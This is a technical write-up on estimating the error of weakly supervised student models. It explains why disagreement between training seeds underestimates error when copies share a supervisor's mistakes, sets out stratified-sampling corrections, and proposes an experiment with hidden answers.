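GDE equates the disagreement between copies trained on one supervisor's labels with their expected error, which is the same for every copy. If two students are trained on different supervisors' labels, their expected errors can differ, so one disagreement rate cannot estimate both.

Suppose student A and student B learn from different supervisors and take a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. Each repeats a fixed set of its own supervisor's mistakes and makes no others. Copies trained on the same supervisor's labels give identical answers, so seed disagreement is zero. In the last column, a separate coin toss picks the supervisor for each student in a pair, so half of the pairs share a supervisor.

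| A's mistakes | B's mistakes | Mistakes in common | Average error | Disagreement between A and B | Expected disagreement with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 150 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

The average error is 200 in every row, but A and B disagree on between 0 and 400 questions, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If both students get exactly the same questions wrong, the second supervisor adds nothing. If they share no mistakes, disagreement is twice the average error.

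Disagreement between A and B equals their average error in two rows. In one, both students make 200 mistakes, so the estimate is right for each. In the other, A makes 300 mistakes and B makes 100, all of which A also makes, so the estimate of 200 is wrong for both. Someone who sees only the disagreement rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues allows any source of randomness, including the choice of supervisor, but it applies to students drawn independently from one population. Choosing supervisors by coin toss meets this condition, but always pairing A with B does not. With coin tosses, average error minus expected disagreement equals the number of mistakes in common. GDE then holds only if the supervisors' students have no mistakes in common, and even then it gives the average error over both supervisors, not the error of the student someone plans to use.

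Disagreement between A and B does set a lower bound on their average error, which must be at least half the disagreement rate. If copies of A never disagree with each other but A and B disagree on 200 of the 1,000 questions, the average error of A and B must still be at least 10%.

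## How can the underestimate be measured and corrected?

Correcting seed disagreement takes some correct answers, but comparing the copies reduces how many. On a yes/no question where two copies differ, exactly one of them is wrong. The question therefore adds half an error to their average, whichever copy it is. Only the questions on which the copies agree can hide errors. From the accounting for a pair,

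average error = seed disagreement / 2 + share of questions on which both copies are wrong.

Comparing the copies' answers gives their disagreement rate. Estimating how often both are wrong requires finding the correct answers to a random sample of the questions they agree on.

### Checking 200 agreed questions

In the earlier 1,000-question example, true error is 20% and seed disagreement is 5%. Two copies agree on 950 questions, and both are wrong on 175 of those, or about 18.4%. The 175 include the 150 questions on which every copy repeats the supervisor's mistake and about 25 of the 100 on which the copies split evenly.

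Suppose a checker finds the correct answers to 200 of the 950 questions, and the copies turn out to be wrong on 37, or 18.5%. Then

estimated error = 0.05/2 + 0.95 × 0.185 = 0.201

standard error = 0.95 × √(0.185 × 0.815 / 200) = 0.026.

The estimate is 20.1%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 25%. Disagreement alone would have given 5%.

The saving in labels is small. Checking 200 questions drawn at random from the whole test and counting one copy's mistakes gives a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the agreed questions. Scoring both copies on the random questions brings it down to 2.7. (These figures assume a large pool of questions. If the pool is exactly 1,000, then 2.6 and 2.8 become 2.3 and 2.5.)

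A short formula shows why. If *e* is the average error, *d* the disagreement and *n* the number of agreed questions checked, the variance of the estimate is

[*e*(1 − *e*) − *d*(2 − *d*)/4] / *n*.

Without the part that contains *d*, this is the variance for one copy on a random sample. If disagreement were 20%, equal to the error, 88 agreed questions would give as precise an estimate as 200 random ones. At 5% disagreement, about 170 agreed questions are needed. The method therefore saves the fewest questions when disagreement underestimates the error most.

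Detecting a large underestimate takes far fewer labels than measuring it. If the true error were only 5%, as the disagreement suggests, the copies would be wrong on about 2.6% of the questions they agree on. Checking 50 of these questions would then turn up five or more wrong answers only about 1% of the time, compared with about 97% of the time in the example.

The correct answers for a random sample of the whole test can also be reused to score any copy, supervisor or training step, because they depend only on the questions. A sample of the questions on which one pair agrees is suitable only for that pair, because another pair will agree on different questions.

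The estimate is for the average error of the two copies, and either copy's error may be higher or lower than that by up to half the disagreement, here 2.5 points. With more than two copies, measuring the average error on a disputed question can require knowing the correct answer. If nine out of ten copies answer "yes", their average error on the question is 10% if "yes" is correct and 90% if it is wrong.

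### More than two possible answers

On a multiple-choice question, two copies that differ may both be wrong. Each disputed question then adds between half an error and a whole one, so

shared errors + disagreement/2 ≤ average error ≤ shared errors + disagreement.

For example, two copies answering 1,000 such questions might agree on 700 and be wrong on 140 of those. On the other 300, they give different answers, and both are wrong on half of them. Checking only the questions they agree on can at best show that their average error is between 29% and 44%. Finding the actual average, 36.5%, also requires labels for some of the disputed questions.

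Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling. It divides the questions into groups, samples each group, and weights the results by group size. With 200 labels split in proportion to size (140 agreed questions and 60 disputed ones), the standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for scoring both copies on 200 random questions. Neyman allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. Here it would move 18 labels from disputed to agreed questions and lower the standard error only to 2.5. For yes/no questions, the two copies' average error on a disputed question is always one half, so Neyman allocation assigns every label to agreed questions.

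### Choosing which questions to check

The agreed questions can be divided further if something predicts which shared answers are wrong. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested this kind of division on CLIP, the pretrained image model, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024). They formed ten groups of images by predicted accuracy and sampled each in proportion to its size. Compared with simple random sampling, this cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and about fivefold on a set of car photographs, but did not reduce the number on a third dataset.

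Proportional sampling is safer than Neyman allocation. Fogliato and colleagues show that, with large groups, proportional sampling is never less precise than simple random sampling, however poor the predictions. Neyman allocation can be less precise because it relies on a guess at how much errors vary within each group. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to the images on which CLIP was most confident, although accuracy there varied considerably. The same could easily happen with a weakly supervised student, whose copied mistakes may be among its most confident answers. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016), which groups examples by the classifier's outputs alone, proposes an iterative version of optimal allocation instead of a fixed one.

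The trust function of Uzunoğlu and colleagues could be used to form the groups. It predicts whether a supervisor's answer is correct, so where the copies give the same answer, it also predicts whether they are correct. Its scores don't need to be accurate, because the labels drawn from each group show how often the copies are wrong there.

The difference estimator also uses predictions, but after sampling. It adds the average predicted error over all questions to the average correction found on the labelled ones. Bad predictions don't bias it, but they can make it less precise. With seed disagreement as the prediction, the example gives 5% plus a correction of about 15 points. The standard error with 200 random labels is 2.9 points, slightly larger than it would be if we ignored the disagreement, because the prediction counts each disputed question as a whole error instead of half of one.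 Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that uncalibrated predictions sometimes made this estimator much worse than a plain average.

### Where trusted answers come from

All of these methods assume that someone can find the correct answer to any question in the sample. In the weak-to-strong setting the supervisor often can't, so the trusted answers have to come from a slower or more expensive source, such as specialists with much more time, tests that run the code, or the eventual outcome of a forecasted event.

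Such sources may cover only the easier questions. Suppose that, in the 1,000-question example, a checker can settle 600 of the 950 agreed questions, and the copies are wrong on 24 of them. The remaining 350 contain the other 151 shared mistakes. A sample of 200 from those 600 questions would show about 4% wrong. Applying this rate to all the agreed questions gives an estimated error of 6.3%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. This estimate is less than a third of the true error, even though its standard error is small.

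A summary should treat the error on the hard questions as unknown, because nobody can check them. Disputed questions add 2.5 percentage points to the total error and easy ones add 2.4. The hard ones could add anything from 0 to 35, so the total error is between 4.9% and 39.9%. Checking more easy questions cannot narrow this range.

Success on easy questions is weak evidence of success on hard ones. In OpenAI's original weak-to-strong study, researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models did well on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

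The checker's mistakes also bias the estimate, in a direction that depends on their pattern. If a checker is wrong at random on 5% of the agreed questions, the estimate in the example rises from 20% to 23%, because most of the checker's mistakes turn right answers into apparent errors. If the checker shares the supervisor's misconception on half of the 175 questions, the estimate falls to about 11%. People with the same training as the supervisor are therefore poor checkers, even if they are careful.

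In Li and Cai's theory, comparing supervisors reveals how each one's error differs from the group's average error, but not the error they share. A small set of clean labels, which Li and Cai call anchors, can reveal the shared error. The number of anchors needed to choose the supervisors' weights depends on how many comparisons between supervisors remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. Li and Cai explicitly assume that the anchors are a random sample and that their errors average out to zero on every kind of question. The second condition fails if the person checking the labels shares the supervisor's misconception.

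*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) recommends measuring error on annotated data, even if the sample is small, because a student could fit its teacher well and still perform badly. The students in this study were small models trained on other models' labels to find where people in pictures are looking.

The same answers can be used to score the supervisor's labels. In the gaze experiments, ranking ten label sources by label error gave almost the same order as ranking them by the students' test error, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90 for two sizes of student. This check needs no student training, but it detects only large differences between sources. The earlier bounds on a student's error also require the supervisor's error rate.

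### Carrying an offset to another task

Measuring the gap between error and disagreement on one task and adding it as a fixed offset on others avoids the expense of labelling every task. In the example, the offset is 15 points. This correction works only if the balance between shared errors and one-sided errors is the same on the new task.

The ratio of seed disagreement to error differed between tasks in the RoBERTa results of Zhou and colleagues. Dividing the 3.2% disagreement on QNLI by BoolQ's ratio of 0.35 predicts an error of about 9%, but the measured error was 5.5%. With weak labels, the supervisor's pattern of errors can also change from task to task.

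An offset can change sign during training. In the earlier example of a habitual mistake that copies learn at different times, disagreement exceeds the error at first and falls below it later. An offset measured early would then lower an estimate that is already too low.

Even with the same training recipe, how a student compares with its supervisor can also depend on the amount of training data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a small network trained on a weaker model's labels. With 75 examples, it fitted the labels perfectly and remained about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000, it surpassed the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued. The experiment measured accuracy rather than disagreement.

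The gap between error and disagreement was steady in Kirsch and Gal's image experiments, so an offset might carry over within one dataset. However, they also show that CACE computed with a single bin equals the size of this gap. Measuring the offset therefore measures calibration, which worsened on their second dataset. They point to a related method by Garg and colleagues (2022), which chooses a confidence cutoff using labelled familiar data, then uses that cutoff to predict accuracy on new data. Its predictions became less accurate as the new data differed more from the familiar data.

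A fresh check of about 50 agreed questions on the new task would reveal a badly wrong offset but would not confirm a good one very precisely, because the check's standard error is about 5 points in the 1,000-question example.

### An experiment with hidden answers

Researchers could use existing benchmarks to test whether copies of a strong student share their supervisor's mistakes. They would hide the correct answers during training and use them only for scoring.

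The training takes modest compute. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used at most 20,000 examples per task, split equally between supervisor and student. GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. Each model trained for two epochs, and all the experiments ran on one machine with eight GPUs. A broader test could use the 15 tasks and openly available models that Goel and colleagues used.

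For each task, the experiment needs three sets of labels on identical questions:

- the weak supervisor's answers;
- the correct answers with random flips, at the supervisor's error rate;
- the correct answers.

The flips should match the supervisor's error rate separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". Otherwise, the two sets of labels would differ in their balance of answers as well as their pattern of errors. All labels should be simply "yes" or "no", because a supervisor's probabilities carry information that a flipped label lacks. Training another group of students on the probabilities would show whether the result holds for the usual training method.

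Twenty seeds per label set give 190 pairs of copies. For 15 tasks and one pairing of supervisor and student, this requires 900 training runs. Three seeds would be too few. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares three seeds of a model trained on its own majority-vote answers, all scored on the same 175 problems. With one seed, the model learned 20 problems and lost 11. With the other two, it learned 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24. The researchers report the spread instead of pooling so few seeds.

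Jiang and colleagues found that small groups of copies inflate CACE, so estimating it takes more copies than estimating disagreement does. Using the same number of copies for every label set keeps the comparison fair, and training 100 copies on one or two tasks would show how much smaller groups inflate CACE.

Using more seeds can't make up for having too few test questions. In the 1,000-question example, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points with a single pair of copies. With unlimited copies, the standard error would still be 1.1 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

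Another control is to evaluate one copy repeatedly. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports accuracies of 75%, 31% and 69% on a mathematics test for three training seeds, while resampling answers from one fixed model typically changed accuracy by only 0.6 points on large tests. Sampling can matter much more for individual questions. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used sampled answers to sort problems by difficulty and compared the resulting sets across training seeds. Re-evaluating one fixed model reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds with 32 samples per problem, and about 74% with 128. Students that choose the more probable of two answers avoid almost all of this noise, but a repeat run would confirm it.

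### What to record

The researchers should save every copy's answers to the same test questions at several points in training. From these they can calculate true error, seed disagreement, student-supervisor disagreement, the rate of shared errors, and CACE against both the correct answers and the weak labels. They should separately count the shared errors on which the supervisor gives the same wrong answer.

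The group with random flips also needs flipped labels on its test questions, so that its CACE against the training labels has the same meaning.

For each copy, corrections should be counted separately from new mistakes. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) reports how many wrong labels the student fixed and how many correct ones it got wrong in every training run. The researchers preregistered their measures of label reproduction and error correction before training the students. Preregistration would also be useful here, because with many tasks and training steps to choose from, it is easy to find one that supports either view.

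### Which results would settle the matter

One reasonable threshold for a large underestimate is disagreement less than half the true error at the end of training. The disagreement-to-error ratios below are illustrations, not predictions.

| Weak labels | Random flips | Correct labels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Copies share the supervisor's patterned mistakes |
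| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Wrong labels cause shared errors, whatever their pattern |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The pretrained model or the training recipe causes shared errors |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | There is no large underestimate |

A result like the top row would confirm the main worry if it held on most tasks and if shared errors matching the supervisor's made up most of the gap. CACE should then be large when measured against the correct answers and much smaller when measured against the weak labels. Disagreement under weak labels that stayed within about 10% of the true error across tasks and training steps would instead refute a large underestimate for these students. Copies whose training failed should be reported separately because they could produce such a match by accident.

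If the ratios were similar under weak and correct labels, the underestimate would remain, but the supervisor would not be its cause. Students trained on correct labels make fewer errors, so the ratio alone could mislead, and the comparison should also include the gap in percentage points.

Because all the answers are known, the researchers could also test the corrections on the same data. They could repeatedly draw 200 agreed questions, treat only those answers as known, and count how often the 95% interval contains the true error. They could then predict each task's error with an offset borrowed from another task. With errors like those in the 1,000-question example, the borrowed offset would be worth using instead of 50 fresh labels only if it missed by less than about 5 points on average.
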